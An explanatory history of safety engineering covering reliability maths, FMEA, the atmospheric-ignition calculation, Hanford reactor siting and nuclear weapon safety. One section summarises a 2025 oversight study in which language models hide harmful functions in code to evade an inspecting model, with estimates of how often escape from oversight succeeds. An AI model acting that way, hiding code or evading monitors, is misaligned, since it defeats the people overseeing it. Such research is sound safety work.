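# How safety engineering grew out of nuclear weapons and defence programmes

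## What safety, reliability and risk mean, and where engineers started

Safety engineers study how a technical system could hurt people or damage property and the environment, and they change the system, or the way people use it, until the danger is acceptably small. They work on aircraft, reactors, chemical plants, railways and medical devices. Many of their formal methods took shape between the 1940s and the 1970s in programmes that built nuclear weapons, missiles, submarines and reactors. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now borrow the field's vocabulary to explain why they consider a model fit for release. Engineers give these terms fairly exact meanings, some of them narrower than in everyday speech.

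### The basic terms

Safety means freedom from unintended harm to people, property or the environment. Engineers judge it for a particular system in a particular use, so a crane that is safe on firm ground may be unsafe on a slope. Because the harm must be unintended, the definition covers a bomb accidentally exploding on the loading ramp but not the destruction it causes at its target.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should do, for a stated time and under stated conditions. *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952), a paper for the research organisation RAND, defined it in nearly these terms and used a rocket motor as an example. The engineer sets limits for the thrust and a time for which the motor must burn, then measures a number of motors. The reliability is the fraction whose thrust stays within the limits for the whole time. The same motors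 have a lower reliability if the engineer narrows the limits or requires a longer burn.

Safety and reliability can conflict within one design, since an extra lock against accidents is one more part that can stick in combat. A bomb that never explodes is safe but useless. One that explodes whenever current reaches its detonators may be very reliable and also very dangerous, if lightning or a technician's test meter can supply the current. Carhart's definition does not account for this conflict. It counts a missile that breaks up over open sea and one that falls on a town beside the range as the same failure.

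A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a live firing circuit in a bomb that people are still working on. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and analysts often multiply the two. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills one person gives 0.001 expected deaths a year, and so does a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand. Few people would treat the two alike, which is a reason to report likelihood and severity as well as their product.

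A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which somebody must act and below which they may accept the risk. *The History of Reliability and Safety Technology* treats it as the subject's starting point that no human activity has zero risk and no equipment has a zero failure rate, so engineers have to weigh further reductions in risk against their cost. They therefore need a threshold. Engineers can calculate whether a design falls above or below it, but someone with the authority to do so must decide where to set it, because that depends on what risk people ought to put up with.

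### The series formula

Suppose that a machine works only if every one of its parts works, and that the parts fail independently of one another. Its reliability *R* is then the product of the reliabilities of its *n* parts:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Engineers call such an arrangement a series system, after the links of a chain, and often call the formula Lusser's law. If a machine has 100 parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, *R* is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37, so the machine fails nearly two times in three. For the same machine to reach 0.95, each part would need a reliability of about 0.9995, or roughly one failure in 2,000 uses.

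The name honours Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer, but parts of the familiar story about him are doubtful. Høyland and Rausand write in *A brief history of reliability* that the first ten V-1 flying bombs all failed despite high-quality parts, and that Lusser, brought in as a consultant, quickly derived the product rule. They place the V-1 in Wernher von Braun's group, but von Braun's weapon was the rival V-2 rocket, and Lusser was one of the V-1's own designers. Other accounts date his formal work on reliability to the 1950s, after he had joined von Braun's team at Huntsville, Alabama, in 1953. Carhart was already using the same arithmetic in July 1952. The rule is ordinary multiplication of independent probabilities, so its effect on engineers' expectations matters more than who first wrote it down.

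The main lesson was that good parts were not enough. Carhart calculated that a missile with 50 components, each 99 per cent reliable, would be about 60 per cent reliable, and one with 300 would be about 5 per cent reliable. Air forces generally accepted that about 5 per cent of piloted aircraft would abort a mission. He also calculated that for a missile to match that rate, each component could fail only 1 per cent of the time if there were five major components, and only 0.1 per cent of the time if there were 50.

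One remedy is redundancy, in which a second component takes over when the first fails. Carhart's example was a guidance system with a reliability of 75 per cent. Two of them in parallel both fail with probability ¼ × ¼, or 1/16, so the pair works about 94 per cent of the time, although neither unit has been improved. This gain requires a reliable switch between the two units, and their failures must be independent. If vibration at launch breaks both units whenever it breaks one, the figure stays at 75 per cent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Ignoring it makes a redundant system look more reliable than it is, which is much more dangerous than the error in the series formula, where the simple product is too pessimistic if parts tend to fail together.

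### Why weapons programmes met the problem early

Military equipment was failing in large numbers before anyone had a theory of equipment failure. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, 60 per cent of the airborne equipment that the United States shipped to the Far East between 1941 and 1945 arrived damaged, and the electronics on bombers ran for at most 20 hours without trouble. Reliability had not improved much by 1952, when Carhart cited an estimate that only about a third of the Navy's shipboard electronic gear was working properly.

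Missiles made all this worse. They packed new kinds of propulsion, aerodynamics and electronics into a small, light body, with little room for cooling or spare strength. Most of their components were in series, whereas a piloted aircraft carried standby equipment and a second pilot. Missiles also seldom came back after a flight. After the war the Americans fired 68 captured V-2s at White Sands in New Mexico, and 36 failed. Carhart reported that investigators established the cause of only six failures. In 14 others they knew what had failed but not why, and in the remaining 16 they knew only the general area of the fault, though he warned that the sample was small.

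Until the 1940s most designers relied on trial and error. They dealt with the obvious hazards on the drawing board and corrected the rest as trouble appeared, an approach that became known in aviation as "fly-fix-fly". The V-2 shows how much this method could achieve. Only two of the first 18 rockets succeeded. The Germans fired some 3,000 during development, testing and training, and made about 62,000 changes during production. By the end of the war, reliability in combat had reached 75 or 80 per cent, on Carhart's figures. The rocket had around 30,000 parts, so if every part had been essential, the average part could have failed only about once in 100,000 flights.

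Nobody could develop a nuclear missile in that way. A missile that aborted would usually take its warhead with it, so a 5 per cent abort rate meant, as Carhart put it, throwing away 5 per cent of the atomic missile stockpile. The possible harm to people on the ground was an even stronger reason not to rely on trial and error. *The History of System Safety* traces the discipline to this danger, since nuclear weapons and space travel had to be safe the first time and the consequences of an accident were too great for anyone to learn from accidents. The US Air Force formally abandoned fly-fix-fly in the 1960s, after several of its missiles had exploded.

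According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the short time allowed for missile development forced managers to design and test most subsystems at once. Each subsystem had to be ready for a flight vehicle on a set date, which might be years away. Bases, ground equipment and crews had their own deadlines. A change to one subsystem could disrupt many others, and no one could predict exactly what the finished vehicle would look like. Engineers therefore had to find faults on paper rather than wait for them to appear in the complete machine.

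### Failure modes and effects analysis

The earliest widely used method for doing so is failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. It works from the bottom up, starting with how each part can fail and tracing the effects on the system. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide that the US Defense Department sponsored, sets out the procedure. The analyst first defines what the system must do and draws a diagram of how its parts depend on one another. For every part on the drawings, the analyst then enters on a worksheet each failure mode, its likely cause, and its effect on the part, on the assembly that contains it, and on the whole system. The analyst also records how an operator or a maintenance crew would notice the failure, what, if anything, would compensate for it, and its severity class. Where no design exists yet,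 the analyst can do the same for functions instead of parts.

If a relay in a bomb's firing circuit fails to close on command, the bomb is a dud. If it closes without a command, part of the path to the detonators can carry current. The first failure mode reduces reliability and the second reduces safety, so a single failure rate for the relay would hide the most important difference between them. The finished worksheet should list single-point failures, in which the failure of one part brings down the system, and failures that no one would detect.

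A second stage, criticality analysis, ranks the entries. For each failure mode, the analyst multiplies the part's failure rate λ by the share α of its failures that take this form, the probability β that the failure leads to the outcome in question, and the operating time *t*. Published failure data put spurious closing at about 26 per cent of relay failures. In an invented example, a relay has a failure rate of one per million hours, an even chance of causing the bad outcome if it closes spuriously, and ten hours of operation. Its criticality number for spurious closing is 0.26 × 0.5 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.3 in a million. The Reliability Analysis Center advises treating the results only as indicators of relative severity, because analysts set them subjectively.

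FMEA also differs in kind from a reliability calculation. Potts (1977), in *A Study of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, explained that a reliability analysis estimates the probability of success, while an FMEA assumes that a failure has happened, however unlikely, and traces its effects. That makes it good at exposing a rare but disastrous failure that an average would hide. But because it considers failures one at a time, it can miss two faults that are harmless separately and deadly together. The fault tree, which starts from the accident and works down to its causes, later helped to fill this gap.

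The usual account traces FMEA to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, counts from that year but notes that authors disagree about both the date and the organisation. The Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA, which did not exist until 1958. *Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* credits the Grumman aircraft company's work on flight controls. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard also numbered 1629, lists predecessors from 1974 and 1977 on its cover but none from 1949.

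The method also does not seem to have spread quickly as a settled routine. Potts, an Air Force captain, complained in 1977 that his service required an FMEA on every major purchase but that no manual or military standard explained how to do one, so each contractor interpreted the requirement in its own way. (The Navy had in fact issued a standard for ships three years earlier.) The 1949 date may well be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The rival accounts place the method's origins in American military and aerospace work.

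### Older and civil roots

Only part of safety engineering came out of weapons work. System safety, the discipline of controlling hazards throughout a system's life instead of after accidents, owes much to defence programmes. Probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often accidents of each size should occur, also owes much to them, but at least as much to nuclear reactors. Safety engineering as a whole is older and has more varied origins. *The History of Reliability and Safety Technology* describes a field that several branches of engineering built separately and later joined together.

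British law required factory owners to fence dangerous machinery from 1844. In the 1850s, railway engineers were installing interlocking, which mechanically prevents a signalman from setting conflicting routes. Parliament made it compulsory on passenger lines in 1889. American mechanical engineers issued their first boiler code in the 1910s, after decades of fatal explosions. These rules required specific physical features, such as a minimum plate thickness, a guard over a shaft or a lever that locked. Inspectors could check compliance by looking, without anyone having to estimate a probability.

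Engineers also began to use numbers in civilian work. Høyland and Rausand trace the technical idea of reliability to the years just after the First World War, when engineers compared aircraft with one, two and four engines by accidents per hour of flight. In the early 1930s Walter Shewhart, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out the statistics of quality control for industrial products. About 1939 A. G. Pugsley, a British specialist in aircraft structures, went further and treated an accident rate as a design target. Later accounts usually give his limit as one accident in 100,000 flying hours, though that figure is known largely from secondhand sources.

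The Dutch case is better documented and goes deeper. In February 1953 the North Sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The mathematician David van Dantzig, working for the government's Delta Committee, asked how high the dikes ought to be, and published his answer in the journal *Econometrica* in 1956. In simplified form, let each extra metre of dike cost *k*, let a flood destroy property worth *V*, and let the yearly probability of a flood fall exponentially with the added height *x*, from *p* to *p*e^(−α*x*). With a discount rate δ, which converts future losses into present money, the total cost is

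*kx* + (*pV*/δ)e^(−α*x*)

The first term grows with height and the second shrinks. The sum is smallest where one more metre costs exactly as much as the flood losses it prevents, at

*x* = (1/α) ln(α*pV*/δ*k*)

If each extra metre of dike height cuts the flood probability tenfold, doubling the value of the land behind the dike justifies adding only about 30 centimetres. The calculation produces an acceptable probability of flooding, but someone must first put a price on what the water would destroy and decide whether to include the people who would drown, and at what value. The Delta Committee then recommended that the sea defences of central Holland withstand a water level with a yearly probability of one in 10,000.

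## The Manhattan Project and the Hanford reactors

Van Dantzig could estimate the chance of a flood because the Dutch had long recorded high water along their coast. Nobody had such records for two dangers that the American nuclear weapons programme faced. During the Second World War, physicists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, asked whether an explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and they looked for a limit that no explosion could cross. After the war, government advisers worried about a disastrous accident at Hanford in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium for the bombs. The advisers first proposed a safe distance, then asked for a probability.

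### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller, the physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, if they are hot enough to collide despite their electrical repulsion. Teller feared that a bomb might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei fused, and that the heat from this fusion would set off the same reaction in the surrounding air, until it had spread around the planet.

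According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated the probability of a chain reaction as very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train from Berkeley to discuss the matter with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for the plutonium reactors. Compton recalled in his memoir that the two men wanted further experiments to confirm that the atmosphere would not burn. When the project exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

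Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in August 1946, a year after the test, in a secret Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. They treated ignition as a question of energy balance. A patch of burning air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the patch loses it. In simplified form, each nitrogen nucleus gains energy at the rate

½*N*⟨σ*v*⟩*Q*

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *v* is the relative speed of two colliding nuclei, and *Q* is the energy that one fusion releases. The cross section σ is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets stand for an average over all the collisions in the hot gas, and the half appears because every fusion uses up two nuclei.

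The hot nuclei lose energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape the hot region without heating the air beside it. The three authors called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the burning region cools and the reaction dies out, but if it is below 1, the reaction could spread.

They found that the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature but shrank as the air grew hotter, because faster nuclei fuse more easily. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 million electronvolts (MeV). Physicists often express temperature as an energy per particle, and 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees.

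Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so the margin of 1.6 is less alarming than it would be if it came from best guesses. They credited every fusion with 17.7 MeV, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought relevant, and assumed that all this energy stayed where the fusion released it. For σ they used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as if any two nuclei that touched would fuse. Experimenters who fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen had found reaction cross sections of no more than about an eighth of a barn.

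Heating the air to 10 MeV would also be far beyond any bomb. The fusion products fly some distance before they give up their energy, so the hot region must be large enough to hold them. The paper considered a ball of air nearly 60 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take over a million times the energy that the Trinity bomb released. Many X-rays leaving a region that large would also gain energy by colliding with hot electrons, which would cool the region even faster. The factor of 1.6 did not include this effect, so it added to the margin.

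They thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they could not exclude some more complicated way for the atmosphere to burn. They also noted that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they recommended more work.

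Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, had raised a similar objection that March, before the Navy's underwater bomb test at Bikini. He feared that an explosion might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what would happen so far outside existing experience. His objection matters because an energy balance can rule out only the reactions that someone has thought to include.

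In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the work was so secret that Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, was not told their purpose. The measured cross section was smaller than the geometrical one in LA-602, and bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, a temperature at which nitrogen hardly fuses. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb in 1961 without igniting the atmosphere, but this is weaker evidence than the measurements because nobody would have survived to record an ignition. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans.

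### The "three in a million" figure

The probability that popular accounts attach to this story goes back to a 1959 article in *American Weekly*, "The bomb—the end of the world?", in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. Later writers disagree about what she reported. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, writes that Compton "allegedly" told Buck he had approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* also gives one in three million. Nautilus writes that Compton set a condition that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million, which is nine times the other figure.

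The difference between a result and a condition matters more than the difference in size. Compton would have needed a calculation to report odds of three in a million, but he could set that figure as a risk threshold just by deciding how much risk he would accept.

LA-602 contains a ratio of energies but no probability of ignition, and it would be hard to derive a probability from that ratio. If its physics is right, the atmosphere cannot burn and the probability is zero, but the safety factor of 1.6 does not measure how likely the physics is to be wrong. A figure such as three in a million could therefore only express how confident the physicists were in their own argument. Wiescher and Langanke mention no probability in their summary of Compton's memoir, only the wish for more experiments.

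Bethe's recollections do not support the figure either. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that atomic bombs were "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or the sea. When Horgan interviewed him in 1991, he said he had been completely certain before the test that this would not happen, and that his one worry was whether the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would work. A wartime calculation behind Compton's number may exist, but the number traces back only to what Buck wrote 14 years after Trinity.

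### The Compton constant

The story has nevertheless become a precedent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues (2025) proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, escapes human control. They called the story apocryphal and gave Compton's estimate as less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 30 in a million, which is ten times the usual figure.

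In their own research, they studied how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model tried to defeat another's oversight. In one game, a model hid a harmful function in a computer program and its opponent inspected the code. They scored the models with Elo ratings, as in chess, and then estimated what would happen if the supervised model were rated 400 points above the most capable model that people already trusted. A chess player with that advantage expects to win about ten games in eleven. Even when the trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still, and so on, they estimated that oversight would succeed only 9.4 per cent of the time in a simulated escape attempt and 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate, where a judge choosing a side at random would be right half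 the time.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the same method, applied in more realistic settings, could yield the Compton constant. They also pointed out that one such gamble may not be the last. If each carries a probability *p* of permanent loss of control, and developers repeat it at intervals of τ, then the chance that people are still in control after a time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

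This chance drops below one half after seven rounds if *p* is 10 per cent, and after about 231,000 rounds if *p* is three in a million.

Tegmark wants AI companies to make such calculations before they release a superintelligence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quoted him as saying it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". It also reported that he had calculated a 90 per cent likelihood that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. Engels and colleagues cite much lower estimates, of 10 to 20 per cent from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and a negligible probability from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

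A company that published such a number would at least have to show its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge. But the Trinity precedent is weaker than the name suggests. The physicists could calculate an upper limit on how readily nitrogen would react because the size of a nucleus is known. No comparable limit is known for what a superintelligence could do. Engels and his colleagues used win rates from simplified games in which they had instructed the models to misbehave, and they acknowledged that the real problem might differ. Their project is more like the work of engineers at Hanford in the 1950s, who tried to calculate the probability of a disaster from the behaviour of a reactor's parts.

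### Protection by distance

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the weapons programme after the war, set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in 1947 to review the safety of planned research reactors. Location was already a concern. Argonne National Laboratory, for example, was debating whether to put a test facility in Chicago or in sparsely populated Idaho. Teller led the committee, which soon turned to Hanford, which DuPont had built and General Electric now ran.

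The committee considered the Hanford reactors the least safe of all those the agency owned, according to *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bartel, 2016). The reactors had developed problems that the designers of their emergency shutdown systems had not anticipated. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the committee also feared a runaway reaction more explosive than anyone had previously imagined. Bartel draws partly on a lecture by Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian.

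The committee's remedy was to keep people away. Radioactive material thins out as it travels, and people farther off have more time to leave. Distance also helps whatever has caused the accident, which made it attractive to a committee that did not know what might go wrong. Its rule, which later writers usually trace to the committee's 1950 report WASH-3, was

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *R* is the radius of the exclusion area in miles and *P* is the reactor's power in kilowatts. The power is thermal, meaning the heat that the reactor produces, since the early Hanford reactors generated no electricity. Hanford's B reactor ran at 250 megawatts, or 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so the rule required 5 miles (8 kilometres). The committee wrote that "we cannot possibly recommend settlement of population closer to a pile", as engineers then called a reactor.

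Because the radius grows with the square root of the power, the area grows in direct proportion to the power. The B reactor would need about 79 square miles. A large modern power reactor, which produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need a radius of more than 17 miles and an area of over 900 square miles. An Atomic Energy Commission veteran later called the formula "very conservative and, for reactors now operating, very unrealistic".

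The formula has no term for how likely an accident is, so a well-run reactor with excellent safety devices needs as much land as a neglected one of the same power. An operator therefore gains nothing under the rule by making an accident less likely. In 1950 the committee had reasonable grounds for this caution. It preferred to set aside more land than necessary because it did not know how large an accident might be or how often one would happen.

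Even Hanford, chosen for its isolation, did not have enough land. Some of the circles that officials drew around its reactors on a map crossed the reservation's boundary. The committee then pressed General Electric to find "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any. Shutting the reactors down was hardly an option because the government needed their plutonium for the Cold War. The committee could only advise, and the reactors kept running while the two sides argued.

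### The attempt to calculate a probability

According to Wellock, the committee also observed in 1950 that engineers in other fields routinely assessed risks as probabilities, and said it would no longer be concerned if someone could show that the chance of a reactor disaster was only one in a million. This gave General Electric a numerical target but no method for showing that a reactor met it.

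The company's head of statistics at Hanford proposed a way to estimate the probability of a disaster in a 1953 memorandum, "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". He thought of a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Nobody had seen the whole chain happen, but each link might be common enough to study. Analysts could then estimate the probability of each link and combine the results without waiting for a disaster. In an invented example, if a disaster requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails independently once in 100 demands, all three will fail on one demand in a million.

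Eight months later the company realised that it could not produce realistic figures. Bartel gives several reasons. The analysts had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail. The form of the plant's failure records did not suit the statistical method. Neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics. Wellock adds that the company had too little operating experience and too little computing power. In his lecture he said that the probabilities produced by such early methods were not "in the same solar system" as reality.

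Better record-keeping and training could have solved some of these problems, but not the shortage of experience. If a plant has run for *n* reactor-years without a disaster, the most that can be said with 95 per cent confidence is that the yearly probability of one is below about 3/*n*. Thirty reactor-years, roughly what Hanford had accumulated by 1953, would rule out only rates above about one disaster per ten reactor-years. Showing by experience alone that the probability was below one in a million per year would take about three million reactor-years without a disaster. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, noted that there had so far been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. Analysts therefore had no record of such accidents to check their calculations against.

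The missing accident sequences were a worse problem, because every sequence that analysts overlook makes their estimate of the probability of a disaster too low. They can also underestimate the probability of a sequence they have listed if they overlook a common-cause failure. If one electrical fire could disable all three safeguards in the example above, and such a fire occurred in one of every 10,000 cases where the safeguards were needed, the true risk would be about 100 times the calculated one.

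Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could guard against much of their ignorance by making pessimistic assumptions about what they did not know. Doubling the assumed reactivity of nitrogen raises the calculated danger, which makes a reassuring answer more trustworthy. The Hanford statisticians could likewise have assumed higher failure rates for pumps and valves, but not for failures they had not thought of. Bridgman's complaint about the limits of imagination applied to both calculations, but it was a more serious problem at Hanford, where a reactor had thousands of parts and many operators, than in the nitrogen calculation, which involved a problem largely governed by a few physical processes.

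The committee's distance rule depended much less on foreseeing the cause of an accident, though it still relied on contamination spreading no farther than expected. Anyone with a map could also check whether a site complied. But the rule required more land than Hanford had, and it did not protect workers on the site.

The answers also differed in how much judgment they left to the people in charge. A safety factor above 1 means the fire goes out, and no official has to decide whether that is good enough. A distance of 5 miles leaves some danger just beyond it, and a probability of one in a million still allows the disaster, so somebody has to accept the remaining risk on behalf of the people who live nearby. At Hanford the committee proposed its own standard, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which would have had to enforce it, also wanted the plutonium.

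General Electric kept studying how individual components and systems failed, hoping to combine its findings into a complete model. In 1964 its staff admitted that the effort had not succeeded. By then, engineers on the Minuteman missile were using fault trees, which General Electric and other nuclear companies adopted later in the decade.

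## Keeping nuclear weapons from exploding by accident

General Electric never managed to show that the chance of a disaster at Hanford was below one in a million. The engineers who designed nuclear weapons used the same figure as their limit on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, and they could not demonstrate from experience that they had met it either. By the 1970s they had stopped relying on estimates of how often an accident would defeat a weapon's safety devices, and instead tried to build devices whose behaviour in an accident they could predict.

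*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is an insider's account of this history. William Stevens handled nuclear weapons as an Army officer in the early 1950s, joined Sandia in 1957 and later ran its first department for weapon safety. Sandia, in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. "S2C" stands for safety, security and use control. Use control means stopping anyone from setting off a weapon without authority.

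### Reliability came first

The first bomb designers worried more about duds than accidents. In the 1940s the United States had enough enriched uranium and plutonium for only a few weapons, so each one had to work. According to Stevens, designers at Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one failure in 50,000 uses, although some parts were ordinary commercial goods, including clockwork timers from household ovens. They used redundancy to make up for the poor parts. When fissile material became more plentiful in the early 1950s, a joint committee of weapon designers and military officers relaxed the goal by several orders of magnitude, which made bombs much easier to design and produce.

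In 1951 Sandia set up a group of reliability specialists who were partly independent of the engineers developing the weapons. Sandia soon also used the group's methods to calculate whether each bomb design met a numerical limit on the probability of a premature explosion. The military services had set this limit because a bomb that exploded too early after release would destroy the aircraft that dropped it. The limit protected American aircrews in wartime but did not cover people living near air bases in peacetime, because nobody yet thought a numerical limit was needed for them.

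### From separation to probability

The military prevented early nuclear bombs from exploding by accident by storing them without their fissile cores. Civilian custodians from the Atomic Energy Commission held the cores, and a bomber's crew inserted one only when preparing to attack, usually after take-off. Without its core, a bomb cannot produce a nuclear explosion, even in a fire or crash. Stevens therefore calls this form of control absolute rather than probabilistic, with deliberate human action as the only exception.

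Accidents were already common. In February 1950 a B-36 bomber developed mechanical trouble over British Columbia, and its crew dropped their bomb into the Pacific and bailed out. Four more accidents followed that year. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Jason Weaver, also a Sandia engineer, counts more than 30 further accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. He thinks the early ones carried no risk of a nuclear explosion, because the core was not in the bomb.

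But inserting a separate core took time, and commanders wanted weapons they could use at once. In the mid-1950s, designers began to seal the core inside the weapon during production, which also used the fissile material more efficiently. These weapons entered the stockpile in 1957. By then the Strategic Air Command was keeping some of its long-range bombers fuelled, loaded and ready to take off. A sealed weapon always contained everything it needed to explode, so its safety depended on switches and on the design of its explosive parts, either of which could fail.

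The weapon agencies settled on a limit of one nuclear detonation in a million exposures, where an exposure is a single event, such as a fire or a crash, that might set the weapon off. They also had to define a nuclear detonation, because the shell of conventional explosive around the core could go off in a crash and cause a little fission without producing anything like the weapon's full power. They defined it as a release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT, roughly a ten-millionth of the yield of the Nagasaki bomb.

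Under this definition, a weapon could meet the limit and still scatter plutonium over a town, because a purely conventional explosion does not count. Officials set a separate rule for plutonium. They assumed that all the explosives in a group of stored weapons would go off together, and they limited the plutonium in the group so that a person at the fence would receive no more than a fixed dose of radiation. Like the exclusion distance around a reactor, this rule did not require estimating the probability of an accident.

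Defence officials had also tried to work out what risk the public would accept. Weaver describes a 1950s Defense Department study that assumed Americans would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as natural disasters such as major earthquakes. It recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for the less powerful atomic bombs. The second figure would allow about an 8 per cent chance of at least one accidental atomic explosion in ten years.

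The study acknowledged that it had neglected public reaction, a serious omission. A government that stores bombs near a city has chosen to expose its people to the danger and, unlike with an earthquake, will have to answer for the result. Stevens thought that comparing nuclear weapons with other risks was at best counterproductive, and that the government should agree on a threshold for these weapons alone, with the President's approval.

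### Independent reviewers and deliberate misuse

Until 1957 the Sandia engineers who discussed electrical safety were also responsible for delivering the weapons on time. Stevens recalls that Del Olson, an engineer working on one of the first safety switches, reported a technical problem that threatened the production schedule. A vice-president told him that no delay was acceptable. Olson and his colleagues fixed the problem in time, but Stevens concluded that top management had been willing to give up some safety to stay on schedule.

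That year Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia who had become Secretary of the Air Force, grew worried about the new sealed weapons. His concern led to a review of the designs by a board of military officers under a Navy captain, William Klee. Within two months the board recommended changes, some of them fundamental. Some people at Sandia accused it of nit-picking and "what-iffing", but the laboratory spent a year working through its findings.

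The Air Force then formed a standing group to review the safety of each weapon together with its aircraft or missile, its crew and its procedures. Olson credited one of its members, Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, with the idea of "positive measures", meaning features or procedures that exist mainly to keep a weapon safe. Rawlings had realised that hardware alone could not make a weapon safe enough, because soldiers and airmen would be handling it.

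In 1960 the government extended this kind of review to all the services and adopted four standards, which the Department of Defense has repeated in later manuals. The standards require positive measures to keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear yield, to prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, to prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and to keep weapons physically secure. None of the standards is numerical, though the reviewers at first also used probability calculations. Stevens says they gradually gave these up and judged each complete system qualitatively, leaving the calculations to others.

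The standards distinguish deliberate acts from inadvertent ones because engineers had found that protecting against one did not guarantee protection against the other. In 1958 the Air Force reviewers wrote that anyone with enough knowledge, time and intent could detonate any of the warheads they had studied, and that physical security was the main obstacle. In October of that year Fred Iklé, a social scientist at RAND, published a study of the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, which according to Stevens brought the danger to national attention. Iklé's work helped to establish a programme for screening people in critical positions, and it may have contained the first suggestion of a lock sealed inside the warhead. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American weapons in NATO countries.

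Stevens held that the risk of deliberate misuse cannot meaningfully be expressed as a probability. Unlike a fire, a saboteur looks for the weakest barrier, and someone who has learned to defeat one barrier may well have learned how to defeat the next. The risk also depends on who is trying, what they know and how much time they have, and any of these can change while the weapon stays the same. Analysts therefore had to work through particular threats. Sandia also employed specialists to play the adversary and attack the controls. Such tests can show how long a skilled team needs to get through, but not how likely anyone is to try.

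### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two hydrogen bombs on board. Five of the eight crew survived. One bomb fell freely and broke apart in waterlogged farmland. The Air Force dug 50 feet down but did not recover all of the bomb's uranium, and then bought the right to stop others from digging there. The other bomb's parachute opened, and it landed almost undamaged.

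Parker Jones, who supervised safety reviews at Sandia, reconsidered the accident in a secret 1969 memorandum. Weaver reports that the second bomb had four safety mechanisms, and that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. A single switch, still set to "safe", had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Military spokesmen in the 1960s were far more reassuring about weapon accidents. One said that the chances of a nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely".

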